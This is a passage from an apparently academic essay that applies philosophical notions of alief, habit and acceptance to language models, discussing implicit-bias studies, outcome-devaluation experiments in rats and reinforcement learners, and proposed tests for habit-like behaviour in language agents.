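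The argument from the bottle is the weaker of the two. If a participant's fear comes when she looks at the labelled bottle and fades when she looks away, she will hesitate only over that bottle, and her hesitation doesn't require an attitude toward a proposition. The effect of washing the bandana is harder to explain by association. But naming a price is a deliberate act, unlike trembling, so the fans may have a strange belief even if the visitor does not.

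Mandelbaum also objects that alief adds a mental kind without adding an explanation. Fear accounts for the visitor's feeling and a motor response accounts for her backing away, so it isn't clear what the bundle explains beyond what its parts do. Gendler anticipates a similar objection, and replies that needing three words to describe a state does not show that it is made of three states, and that belief and desire may have developed out of such bundles. She also thinks the new kind is justified, because without it we would have to attribute absurd beliefs to sensible people or give up the usual connection between belief and action. Mandelbaum is willing to attribute the absurd beliefs. He says he would change his mind if there were states that have propositions as their content but are largely unaffected by evidence and change only through something like repeated exposure, which would make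 aliefs resemble habits.

### Do aliefs answer to anything?

Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, has doubts about two features that are meant to set alief apart from belief, namely that its representation does not have to be accurate and that it leads to behaviour without the help of a desire.

Automatic responses can be accurate. In one experiment, people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money overall. Well before they could report any difference between the decks, players began to favour the good ones and to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad ones. Most could not explain their preference until about the 80th card. Other psychologists think that better questions would have shown that players knew something earlier, but they agree that players needn't consult this knowledge consciously. In another experiment, Olson and Fazio hid pairings of Black faces with positive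 words, and of white faces with negative words, in a long stream of other images. White American participants did not notice the pattern, yet they lost their usual automatic bias, and the effect remained two days later. Their answers to questionnaires about race stayed the same. So automatic responses change with experience, even if argument has little effect on them.

The visitor may simply have a very strong and inflexible desire not to fall, which even the appearance of a drop activates. Spider phobia raises another problem. On several measures, phobic people's automatic associations between spiders and danger were about as strong as everyone else's, although one would expect them to be stronger. Phobic people differed in how well they controlled their reaction. Gendler could say that everyone has the same alief about spiders and that some people override it, but she would then have to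 explain when belief takes over from alief. Nagel finds that she has largely left this open.

In *The Normativity of Automaticity* (2012), Michael Brownstein and Alex Madva argue that aliefs are more sensitive to norms than Gendler claims. For example, a museum visitor steps back from a large painting until the view feels right. She doesn't reason about the distance, but she can get it wrong, and the feeling guides her in correcting it. If Brownstein and Madva are right, aliefs can succeed or fail. That doesn't make them beliefs, because the standard here is a good view of the painting, not the truth of a claim. But Gendler could then no longer distinguish belief from alief simply by saying that only belief is subject to norms.

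### Hesitating and refusing

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, thinks it is a mistake to seek one explanation for every case in which people act against what they say, as most of these writers do. In her view, a visitor who hesitates on the walkway believes that it is safe but alieves danger, while a phobic who agrees that it is safe but will not set foot on it has two contradictory beliefs. Gendler would give both of them an alief, and Schwitzgebel would say that both are somewhere in between believing and not believing.

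Albahari holds that either sincere judgement or the right pattern of action and feeling is enough for belief. The pattern has to show that the state tracks accuracy and combines with desires to guide action. She takes this to be the biological function of belief, whereas the function of alief is to speed up reactions by preparing the body. Her test case is a frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly and snaps at it. Gendler's aliefs cannot be mistaken in this way because they respond only to appearances, so Albahari infers that the frog has something more like a belief.

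This is a reasonable way to separate the roles of the two states, but it draws the line in an odd place. Slightly more fear would make a hesitant visitor stay off the glass, and it would be strange if that also gave her a new belief. The spider results also count against the proposal, since they suggest that phobic people lack control over a reaction that others share.

### How the fear got there

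Two people can show the same fear because of different underlying states, and how they acquired the fear can help tell those states apart. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched someone else receive the shocks, and the third was only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed the same response, measured by skin conductance, when they could see the face. Olsson and Phelps then flashed the face too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. The people who had received or watched the shocks still responded, but those who had only been told about them did not.

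The last group's fear seems to have depended on recognising the face and recalling what they had heard, as one would expect of a belief, whereas the cue alone was enough to frighten the shocked group. Later work fits this fairly well. In *Verbal threat learning does not spare loved ones*, people learned from instructions which faces signalled a threat, and their skin responses changed when the instructions did. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* compared people who were told each time the picture that brought a shock changed with people who had to find out from the shocks. Instructions altered learning in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex but not in the amygdala, which many researchers associate with detecting threats automatically.

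The result is less secure for fear learned by watching others. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, 35 men each watched a friend receive shocks. Later, their skin responses to the dangerous cue and the safe one differed only if they could say which was which.

Olsson and Phelps needed a condition in which the two kinds of state would produce different behaviour, because they could not have separated the groups by their histories alone or by their responses to the visible face. An investigator who suspects an alief in a machine needs such a condition too.

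### What an alief would be in a language model

A language model has no body to prepare for action and, as far as anyone knows, feels no fear. Gendler describes alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject, which would exclude any model that isn't conscious. But she calls her definition provisional and allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling, and Nagel treats feeling as common in alief but not essential. On a looser reading, a model would have an alief if a cue in its input activated an associated concept, which then made the model more likely to produce output that conflicts with what it would otherwise assert.

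A model's answers to questions about its feelings are weak evidence of what it feels. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, high after it read a story about a traumatic event, and in between after a relaxation exercise. A model that had learned from text how frightened people fill in questionnaires would produce the same scores. None of the 43 studies of machines that Schulz and Scheuber audited ruled out this explanation.

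If the definition leaves out feeling, though, it may be too easy to satisfy. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the representations in a purely pre-trained model do not have truth as their standard, and they lead to the next word without any obvious desire. By Nagel's two features, everything such a model wrote would come from alief. The term is useful only if it applies to some of a model's responses and not others, and that requires something like a belief for those responses to conflict with.

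Developers could copy the fear experiment with three versions of the same model. They would penalise the first whenever it chose an option with a certain symbol, train the second on records of another model receiving the penalties, and tell the third about the penalties in its prompt. They would then disguise the symbol and see which versions still avoided it. Among studies that described a language model's state in psychiatric terms, Schulz and Scheuber found none that had produced that state through the consequences of the model's own actions, so for now the comparison is hypothetical.

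### Models that reject a stereotype and follow it

A model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it but follows it when doing a task is the closest parallel to the visitor on the walkway. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports such biases in word associations, generated text and decisions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues used 33,600 different prompts to test eight models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama generation on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

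On the usual tests GPT-4 did well. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people had failed to work hard, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each. Suppose that the labels are "girl" and "boy" and the words are school subjects. Let a and b be the numbers of humanities and science subjects that the model pairs with "girl", and c and d the corresponding numbers for "boy". The bias score is

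bias = a/(a + b) + d/(c + d) − 1.

The score is 0 if the model spreads the subjects evenly and 1 if it follows the stereotype every time. In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and gave "boy" the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it put all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared.

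In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees that women are bad at managing people. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. As with the word lists, 19 of the 21 stereotypes had an effect, but the effect on decisions was smaller.

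Each additional point of bias in GPT-4's word list was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, with its list still in the context when it decided, so part of the connection may come from continuing a pattern it had just started. Bai and colleagues warn against equating their scores with human ones. The human test measures how fast people sort words, while the models write their associations down.

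These results are also easier to reconcile with the models' stated views than they first appear. Someone who thinks that men and women manage equally well still has to give the management workshop to one of them, and choosing Ben in any single case doesn't contradict her view. The bias shows only over many choices. When Bai and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time instead of comparisons, GPT-4 was less biased, and said yes to female students studying science 91% of the time.

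### Alief, inconsistent belief or patchy training?

The oven-temperature chatbot can help distinguish the possible explanations. Suppose its pre-training text was full of cakes baked at 450°F, and its developers then trained it to answer "350°F" when anyone asks about the temperature. It now answers correctly but still writes 450°F in recipes. If this is an alief, the recipe format should trigger the 450°F response even when the chatbot has just stated the right figure. If the chatbot has inconsistent beliefs, it should also reason from 450°F elsewhere, for instance when it estimates how much electricity a bakery uses. If the error arises simply because the training covered questions and not recipes, it should become more common the less a task resembles the training examples, and a modest number of corrected recipes should remove it.

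There is little evidence of inconsistent belief about social stereotypes. Bai and colleagues designed their decision tasks to match their word lists, so a bias that appears in both has not generalized much. A better test would be whether a model that assigns Ben the management workshop also predicts that his workshop will go better.

The patchy-training explanation has more support. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists, as one would expect if their safety training had prepared them for questions that look like discrimination. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues examined the internal processing of models before and after such training and found that it strengthened the biased associations. When the context left it unclear whether a word like "black" meant a race or a colour, the trained models did not represent race in their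 early processing, so probably nothing triggered their safeguards.

This case differs from the walkway, where the visitor trembles even while thinking that she is safe. A model that hasn't detected that race is involved is more like someone who has forgotten her principles, and Gendler rejected forgetting as an explanation of her own cases.

Patchy training explains why a response survived but not what kind of state produces it, so that state could still be an alief. Bai and colleagues compare the models to people who have learned to give egalitarian answers to questionnaires without losing their old associations, and Gendler would say that such people have aliefs. But those people also believe in equality. If a model's egalitarian answers are only a response to a certain type of question, the model has no belief for an alief to conflict with. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check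 its own biased answers, it mostly failed to find anything wrong with them.

An experimenter could have the models state each candidate's race, and say that race should make no difference, immediately before they choose. This would make their case more like the walkway case. If the bias disappeared, the models would have been overlooking something. If it remained even though they had every opportunity to avoid it, and they then recognised their choices as biased, alief would be a much better description than it is now.

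## Habits and stored values: the outcome devaluation test

A rat cannot state its views, so nobody can show that it acts against them, as Gendler does with the visitor on the glass walkway. Psychologists who study habits instead use a test called outcome devaluation. They train the rat to press a lever for food, make the food worthless to it, and see whether it still presses. If the press is goal-directed, meaning that the rat presses for the sake of the food, it should stop. If the press is a habit, a cue triggers it because pressing earned a reward before, whatever the food is worth now, so the rat should keep pressing.

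A habit guides action and does not look much like a belief. Reinforcement learning offers precise accounts of what an animal or machine with a habit might have learned.

### When rats stop pressing

Experimenters devalue the food either by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or by letting it eat its fill just before the test. They remove the lever during this step, so the rat never learns directly that pressing brings food it no longer wants. During the test the lever is back but delivers nothing. If it delivered the food, even a rat acting from habit would learn that pressing now had a bad result, and would press less. Because no food arrives, the rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces the food and that the food is no longer worth having.

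*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that Adams first found that the result depends on how long the animal has trained, and many later studies agreed. Animals press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but they keep pressing after much longer training. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) links this persistence to a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. When experimenters disrupt this region, animals remain sensitive to devaluation. So a rat that keeps pressing may still know what the lever produces, while another process now controls the pressing.

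Fullness could make an animal press less for any food, and some experiments control for this. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse spent 45 minutes before a test drinking either the flavour of liquid food that it had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Other experiments use two levers and two foods and spoil one of the foods. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* scores the result with a devaluation index:

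index = (V − D) / (V + D).

The score is (V − D)/(V + D), where V is the number of presses on the lever for the food that has kept its value and D is the number on the lever for the devalued food. A rat that presses the first lever 30 times and the second 10 times scores 20/40, or 0.5, and a rat that presses both equally scores 0. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats pressed the lever for the devalued food less whether or not they had received cocaine.

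Long training does not reliably produce a habit, though. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed it less if they had just had alcohol. Since an earlier test, some rats had become less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time. Conversely, *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a kind of lever-press learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation. The amount of practice is therefore a poor guide to whether an animal has a habit.

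### Stored values and computed values

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, divide the classical methods of reinforcement learning into two classes. A model-free learner can store a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. After acting, it corrects the stored value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

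R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate η sets how much each experience changes the stored value.

A model-based learner stores no such value. It learns T(s′|s, a), the probability that an action leads to a given next state, and R(s′), the reward in that state. When it has to choose, it computes

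Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a)[R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the most it can expect to earn from there on.

Suppose that pressing a lever has always produced food worth 1, that nothing further follows, and that the learning rate η is 0.1. The model-free learner has a stored value of 1.0 for pressing. Spoiling the food away from the lever does not change this value, because the rule only updates the value of an action the learner has just taken. In the test, the first unrewarded press lowers it to 1.0 + 0.1(0 − 1.0) = 0.9, the second to 0.81, and the nth to 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1. If the food had not been spoiled, the stored value would fall in the same way, since the learner gets no food during the test either. Experimenters therefore compare animals whose food was devalued with animals whose food was not, rather than waiting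 for the pressing to stop.

The model-based learner computes the value of pressing as 1 × 1 = 1 before the food goes bad and 1 × 0 = 0 afterwards, so it then has no reason to press even once. But it has to work through the consequences each time it chooses, which is slow when there are many, whereas looking up a stored value is quick.

Researchers dispute whether animal habits are stored values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that psychologists' distinction between habits and goals matches engineers' distinction between two kinds of learner. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes the alternative, in which repetition strengthens a habit. On that view, a rat could press a lever simply because it has often done so in the same situation, without relying on any estimate of reward.

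### Passing the test without a model of the world

A third kind of learner stores something in between. It keeps a table M(s, s̃), called the successor representation, of how often it expects to visit each state s̃ after being in state s, with later visits counting for less. It then multiplies these expected visits by the current rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃)R(s̃).

In a hypothetical example, a rat can press one of two levers. The left one opens passage A, which leads to sugar worth 1, and the right one opens passage B, which leads to grain worth 0.2. If we ignore discounting, a successor-representation learner has stored one expected visit to sugar for the left lever and one to grain for the right. The levers' values are therefore 1 and 0.2, so the learner presses left. If the sugar becomes worthless, the values become 0 and 0.2, so the learner switches to the right lever at once and passes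 the devaluation test.

Now suppose that the foods keep their value, but the experimenter swaps where the passages lead and puts the rat directly into each passage to discover the change. The right lever is now the better one. A model-based learner can work this out by combining what it already knew, that the right lever opens passage B, with what it has just learned, that passage B leads to sugar. The successor-representation learner has kept only the total for each lever, and those totals are out of date. It keeps pressing the left lever until it has made the trip from the levers often enough to correct the totals. Mugan and colleagues describe such a learner as responding quickly when rewards change and slowly when the consequences of actions change.

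| Learner | What it stores | Sugar becomes worthless | Passages swap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | the value of each press | keeps pressing left | keeps pressing left |
| Successor representation | the states each press eventually leads to | switches to right | keeps pressing left |
| Model-based | where each single step leads | switches to right | stays with the sugar by switching to right |

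So a rat that stops pressing must store what the lever leads to separately from what that outcome is worth, but it need not consult a step-by-step model of the world. A rat that keeps pressing need not be relying on a stored value either. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* argues that planning can also lead a rat to keep pressing. For example, a rat that fell ill in its home cage might keep pressing because it expects the food in the test chamber to be fine.

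### Is a stored value an attitude?

A stored value of 1.0 for pressing could represent the proposition that pressing here will bring one unit of reward. That proposition becomes false when the lever stops delivering food, and the update rule then moves the number closer to the truth. To that extent the stored value resembles a crude belief. But the learner also chooses its actions by this number, without any separate desire, and the number plays almost no part in inference. If the learner had another record that the food is now poisonous, it could not combine the two, because nothing in the number is about food. By Stich's criterion of inferential integration, the stored value is not a belief.

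Model-free learners can also store a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Most reinforcement learning for language models adjusts a policy directly, so a language agent's habits would probably take this form. A 90% probability of pressing the lever isn't a claim about the lever and can't be true or false. It clearly isn't a belief, but it isn't an attitude toward a proposition either. It is more like a way of acting, which is what Moyal-Sharrock takes a hinge certainty to be.

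In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asks how to understand such a learner's behaviour, starting from Fred Dretske's account of action. For example, a bird finds that red pellets are good to eat and learns to peck at them. The state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. Dretske counts this state as a thought that red pellets are there, and the pecking as an action.

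Butlin objects that the image classifier AlexNet would then be an agent too, since it learned to answer "panda" to pictures of pandas in much the same way. He therefore also requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and promotes reward over a whole series of steps. AlexNet fails this requirement because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A model-free learner meets it because its update rule passes credit for a late reward back to the earlier actions that led to it. A model-based learner meets it by looking ahead.

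A habitual press can be an agent's action, but acting for a reason takes more. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A successor-representation learner passes the devaluation test without searching forward, so passing the test does not show that a learner meets this stronger condition.

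On Dretske's picture, the bird's thought is about the pellets, and its habit is the link from that thought to the pecking. The habit would then be a fact about what the bird's thoughts cause it to do, not a further attitude. This seems right for a stored policy. Such a habit shows that learned agents can have action-guiding states that are not beliefs, but not that these states are attitudes. The stored value is a better candidate for an attitude, mainly because it is a prediction, but that also makes it more like a belief.

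### A devaluation test for language agents

A language agent that wrote 450°F whenever it saw a cake recipe might be acting from habit. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a way to run the devaluation test on such agents. They are interested in compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were now worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Their habits may have been too strong, or their goal-directed control may have been too weak to restrain even ordinary habits, and both would produce the same behaviour in the basic test.

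In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenters then devalue an outcome and test both copies without feedback, so that neither copy learns during the test. For example, an agent might run a bakery in which one cue calls for cakes and another for bread, and both sell for points. The experimenters could devalue the cakes by telling the agent that they are worthless, or by running a separate phase in which cakes earn nothing, without mentioning the change.

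The silent version is closer to what happens to the rat, but harder to set up. If the agent bakes the cakes itself during the separate phase, it may just learn not to bake, so it would have to sell cakes somebody else had made. The experimenters would also have to let the experience change the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or leave a record of it in the agent's context. Otherwise the agent would start the test with no trace of what had happened.

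An announcement avoids these problems. But, as with GPT-4's anxiety questionnaire, the agent might only be continuing a familiar kind of text, in which people stop making things nobody wants. Schulz and Scheuber therefore include a "told copy", which reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour.

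They also want to test what each copy knows and to intervene on its internal workings. If excess habit is the cause, the agent should keep responding after devaluation only if it was trained for a long time, and it should still know which response earns what. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should make it sensitive to devaluation again, much as disrupting the dorsolateral striatum keeps animals sensitive. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, the agent should keep responding after both brief and long training, its knowledge of which response earns what should be poor, and silencing the pathway should not help. They rely mostly on the silencing test, because a model could reproduce the other results from text about habits. But that test requires separate habitual and goal-directed components, which a language model may not have.

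Finding a component that an agent uses is itself difficult. *The Value Axis* (2026) derived a direction in language models' activations from games in which a model guessed a hidden rule and was scored +1 or −1. The direction is meant to indicate whether the model is on the right track. That would make it a kind of value, but one that depends on the conversation so far rather than one stored for a particular action.

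Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested whether a model relies on a direction of this kind. In their text maze, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a square worth plus or minus 15 points, and in some runs a sentence announced the outcome three steps ahead. They found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding to it changed 3.8% of the actions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, while equally large changes in unrelated directions changed at most 1%. But the model barely depended on the direction, since removing it only reduced the difference between the model's actions after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303 on their scale. After the model had trained in the maze by reinforcement learning, removing such directions at three points reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training.

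The same experiment gives a reason not to treat silent and announced devaluation as interchangeable, since they may leave a model in different internal states. Li and colleagues fitted a direction to runs with an announcement and then used it on runs without one. The direction kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage over guessing, depending on the model, even though a message after the wind gave the same change in score in both kinds of run.

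### The nearest results so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full experiment. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists devaluation among the tests used on people, but measures whether models apply their existing abilities to a task. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) adapts a related experiment in which Edward Tolman let rats explore without food before introducing it. Language models that trained first without rewards and then with them did slightly better than models that had rewards throughout. They had evidently learned something useful before there was any reward to store, but we can't tell from the improvement what they had learned.

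The training that Schulz and Scheuber call for is feasible. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trained identical copies of a language model in pairs, and only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. But it had also produced the rewarded sequence in nearly every episode, and the other copy had not, so the two differed in how often they had repeated an action as well as in whether their answers affected their rewards. A habit experiment would need to separate these two differences, since repetition alone may be enough to form a habit.

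Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, come closest to the outcome devaluation test. They first replaced agents' tasks with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let the agents ask what was wanted. In a household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the preceding steps suggested an obvious next one, and in 28.9% when they left a real choice open.

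They then replaced the task in recorded situations with one that made the recorded action wrong. If an agent had chosen blue on a product page, for instance, the new task might ask for red. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded actions and counted how often each one still took the recorded action under the new task. In the household simulation, Ministral-8B did so in 6% of its responses before training, 14% after 20 training steps and 55% after 800. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 1.4% to 21.1% in the household simulation but fell slightly in a shopping simulation, from 10.0% to 8.6%. When they trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning instead, its rate rose in both, from 1.4% to 12.6% in the household simulation and from 10.0% to 34.8% in the shopping simulation.

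This looks much like the effect of overtraining on rats. In one case, a model correctly restated its new task, writing that two phones belonged in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. It seemed to know the goal but act from habit. However, all its training examples began by restating the task, so the restatement may have been as automatic as the action.

Liu and colleagues' experiment also differs from devaluation because it changed the instructions rather than the value of an outcome. They found that the models paid less attention to the task description as training went on, and a model that overlooks a new instruction is like a rat that never noticed the food had gone bad. The fine-tuned models had also learned by imitating recorded actions, not from the rewards of their own actions. Butlin denies that such imitation makes a system an agent, even if it behaves exactly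 like one. The reinforcement learning runs avoid this objection, but they include no separate test of what the model knew and no silencing.

Training can reduce this persistence. Liu and colleagues added training examples that made a response less likely on similar but different tasks, and after reinforcement learning the figure in the shop was 28.4% instead of 34.8%. Similarly, animals tend to go on planning when the best action keeps changing. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a different kind of persistence, which is continuing with a familiar action after it stops working. It trained small language models from scratch on puzzles with a known ideal amount of persistence. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave up on a failed action about as readily as an ideal player. Whether reinforcement learning then made them persist too long depended on how often the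 right action succeeded beforehand and how much chance the training had to reward it.

A language agent could also fail a devaluation test without having a habit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing and translation tasks that were identical except for what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save. Blind judges compared the results. The paper reports a gap between the outcomes that models prefer and the quality of the work they do for them. If the value of an outcome has little effect on how a model works, removing that value will also have little effect. The briefly trained copy in Schulz and Scheuber's design can guard against this problem if it stops when its cakes become worthless.

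## Acceptance and pretence: acting on a claim without believing it

People can act against their beliefs out of habit, but they can also set a belief aside on purpose. In an example from Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a lawyer thinks the evidence shows that her client is guilty, but she reasons from the premise that he is innocent while she tries his case. She stops doing this when she is at brunch with her friends. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would say that in the courtroom she accepts that her client is innocent without believing it. The chatbot that writes 450°F because it was instructed to assume that figure may be doing the same.

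### A feeling and a policy

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen says that someone believes that p if she normally tends to feel that p is true and not-p is false when she considers the matter. She can have this tendency while concentrating on something else. She accepts that p if she has a policy of reasoning from p in a given context when working out what to do or conclude, even if p does not feel true. In *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) describes acceptance as committing oneself to a policy of action.

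Cohen thinks that people choose what to accept but not what to believe. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston says he cannot decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant, and that if he tried to believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". But people can decide which claims to reason from. Alston imagines the captain of a football defence who has to guess the other team's next play. He thinks a run up the middle is most likely, though he is far from sure, and lines up his players for it.

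Alston's comparison of belief and acceptance shows why they are hard to tell apart from outside. Someone who believes that p tends to say yes when asked about it, use it as a premise, draw conclusions from it, act as though it were true, and be surprised if it turns out false. Someone who accepts that p tends to do all of this too, if less confidently, but doesn't tend to feel that p is true. A language model's answers about its feelings are weak evidence of what it feels, so a test for acceptance in machines has to use some other difference.

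Cohen holds that belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. He also holds that acceptance, unlike belief, extends to whatever people can see follows from the claims they accept. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008) applies his distinction to conversation and adds that an acceptance needs only to be useful, not justified. It also repeats Cohen's point that someone who concedes or admits a claim need not believe it. So when a chatbot tells a user to bake a cake at 450°F, its statement alone is poor evidence that it believes the figure.

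Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, count believing, assuming and imagining as ways of accepting, so on their view a chatbot that did any of the three would accept the figure. In *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, Pascal Engel distinguishes acceptance from belief but argues that it depends on belief and is a kind of belief. If Engel is right, finding acceptance in a machine would not show that the machine had an attitude that was not a belief.

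### The same evidence, a different premise

Bratman's cases give the best reason to think that acceptance is not a kind of belief. In one, a man planning a construction project has to decide whether to do it all at once or in two stages. His contractors can give him only a range of costs, and he doesn't want to run out of money, so he takes it for granted that each will charge the top of their range. For example, if three contractors each quoted between $10,000 and $20,000, he would budget for $60,000. But if somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, he might guess $45,000.

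In another case, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence against him is strong. Out of loyalty, the man takes his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, and invites him. He would not take his innocence for granted if he were on the jury. In a third case, a soldier writes in a letter that he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will, since he could hardly plan the day otherwise.

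In these cases, the premise a person uses changes with what they are doing, while the evidence stays the same. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, concludes that attitudes other than belief also guide action. His reason is that someone can reasonably accept a claim in one context and not in another, but it would not normally be reasonable to believe that a contractor will charge $20,000 when budgeting and disbelieve it when betting. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, replies that ordinary beliefs and goals are enough to explain the cases. On his account, the builder believes that the costs could reach the top of the range and wants to avoid financial trouble.

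Soter notices a disagreement between Cohen and Bratman that matters for machines. Cohen holds that people accept every claim they reason from, including those they believe, whereas Bratman treats belief as the default background of a person's thinking and acceptance as an adjustment to it. Soter sides with Bratman and suggests that people who accept a claim stop a belief they already have from having its usual effects on their thinking and behaviour, then guide that thinking and behaviour another way.

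Soter's example is a friend who is usually late for lunch. To accept that he will be on time, she has to arrive early, make no backup plans and avoid dwelling on the times he was late. This takes effort, and she may slip if distracted. Soter points out that someone who accepted a claim with complete success could behave exactly like someone who believed it. The difference would be that the believer behaved this way without trying.

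### Differences an experiment could use

People can often choose to act on a claim even when they cannot choose to believe it. A baker offered $100 to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could not do it, but she could easily agree to plan a menu on that assumption. An experimenter could likewise give a chatbot a practical reason to use the figure but no evidence that it is correct. This is difficult because an instruction can itself be evidence. A bakery's owner who says "assume 450°F" may know that the bakery's ovens run cold. To avoid this problem, the experimenter could tell the chatbot that a coin toss decided which temperature it would have to assume.

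To test dependence on context, the experimenter could copy the builder's bet. Halfway through the recipes, she could offer the chatbot points for correctly predicting what temperature a standard cookbook gives. If the chatbot was only accepting 450°F, it should predict 350°F and then go back to writing 450°F, but if it had come to believe the figure, it should predict 450°F. The prediction has to have consequences outside the exercise, or the chatbot may treat it as part of the exercise.

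Sensitivity to stakes is less useful by itself. The builder would presumably budget less cautiously if running out of money didn't matter, but Paglieri's explanation predicts that too, since anyone unsure about the costs will take fewer risks when a mistake is expensive. Better evidence for acceptance would come from how the builder reasons. If he writes "carpenter: $20,000" in his budget and calculates from that, he is treating the figure as settled, whereas if he weighs the whole range of possible costs against the chance of going broke, he is acting on a degree of belief. A language agent often writes out its reasoning, so an experimenter could look for the same difference there, though the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

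### Pretence

Pretending also involves acting on a claim one doesn't believe. According to *Against False Pretences*, pretence differs from activities such as hypothesizing in that it involves assuming the facts are other than they are. The football captain doesn't assume this, since he thinks a run up the middle is quite likely. But the lawyer thinks her client is guilty, so this difference alone doesn't explain why her attitude is acceptance and not pretence.

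A better explanation comes from children's games. In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Gendler describes two features of make-believe that appear by the age of two. The first is mirroring, where events in the game follow the pattern of real ones, so tipping over a cup of pretend tea counts as spilling it. The second is quarantining, where events in the game have effects only in the game, so the child who spills the pretend tea does not expect the table to be wet.

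Acceptance applies only in some contexts, but within them, unlike pretence, it settles what the person actually does. The builder's assumption about costs determines which contracts he signs, and the lawyer's determines how she runs a real defence. Soter's later paper, *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (2025), describes a case where acceptance and pretence would produce nearly the same outward behaviour. Mateo has good evidence that his best friend Shelby cheated in a statistics exam. He could defend her to everyone while privately brooding on her guilt, but then he would only be pretending that she was innocent. If he accepted that she was innocent, he would also try to keep the suspicion out of his own thinking.

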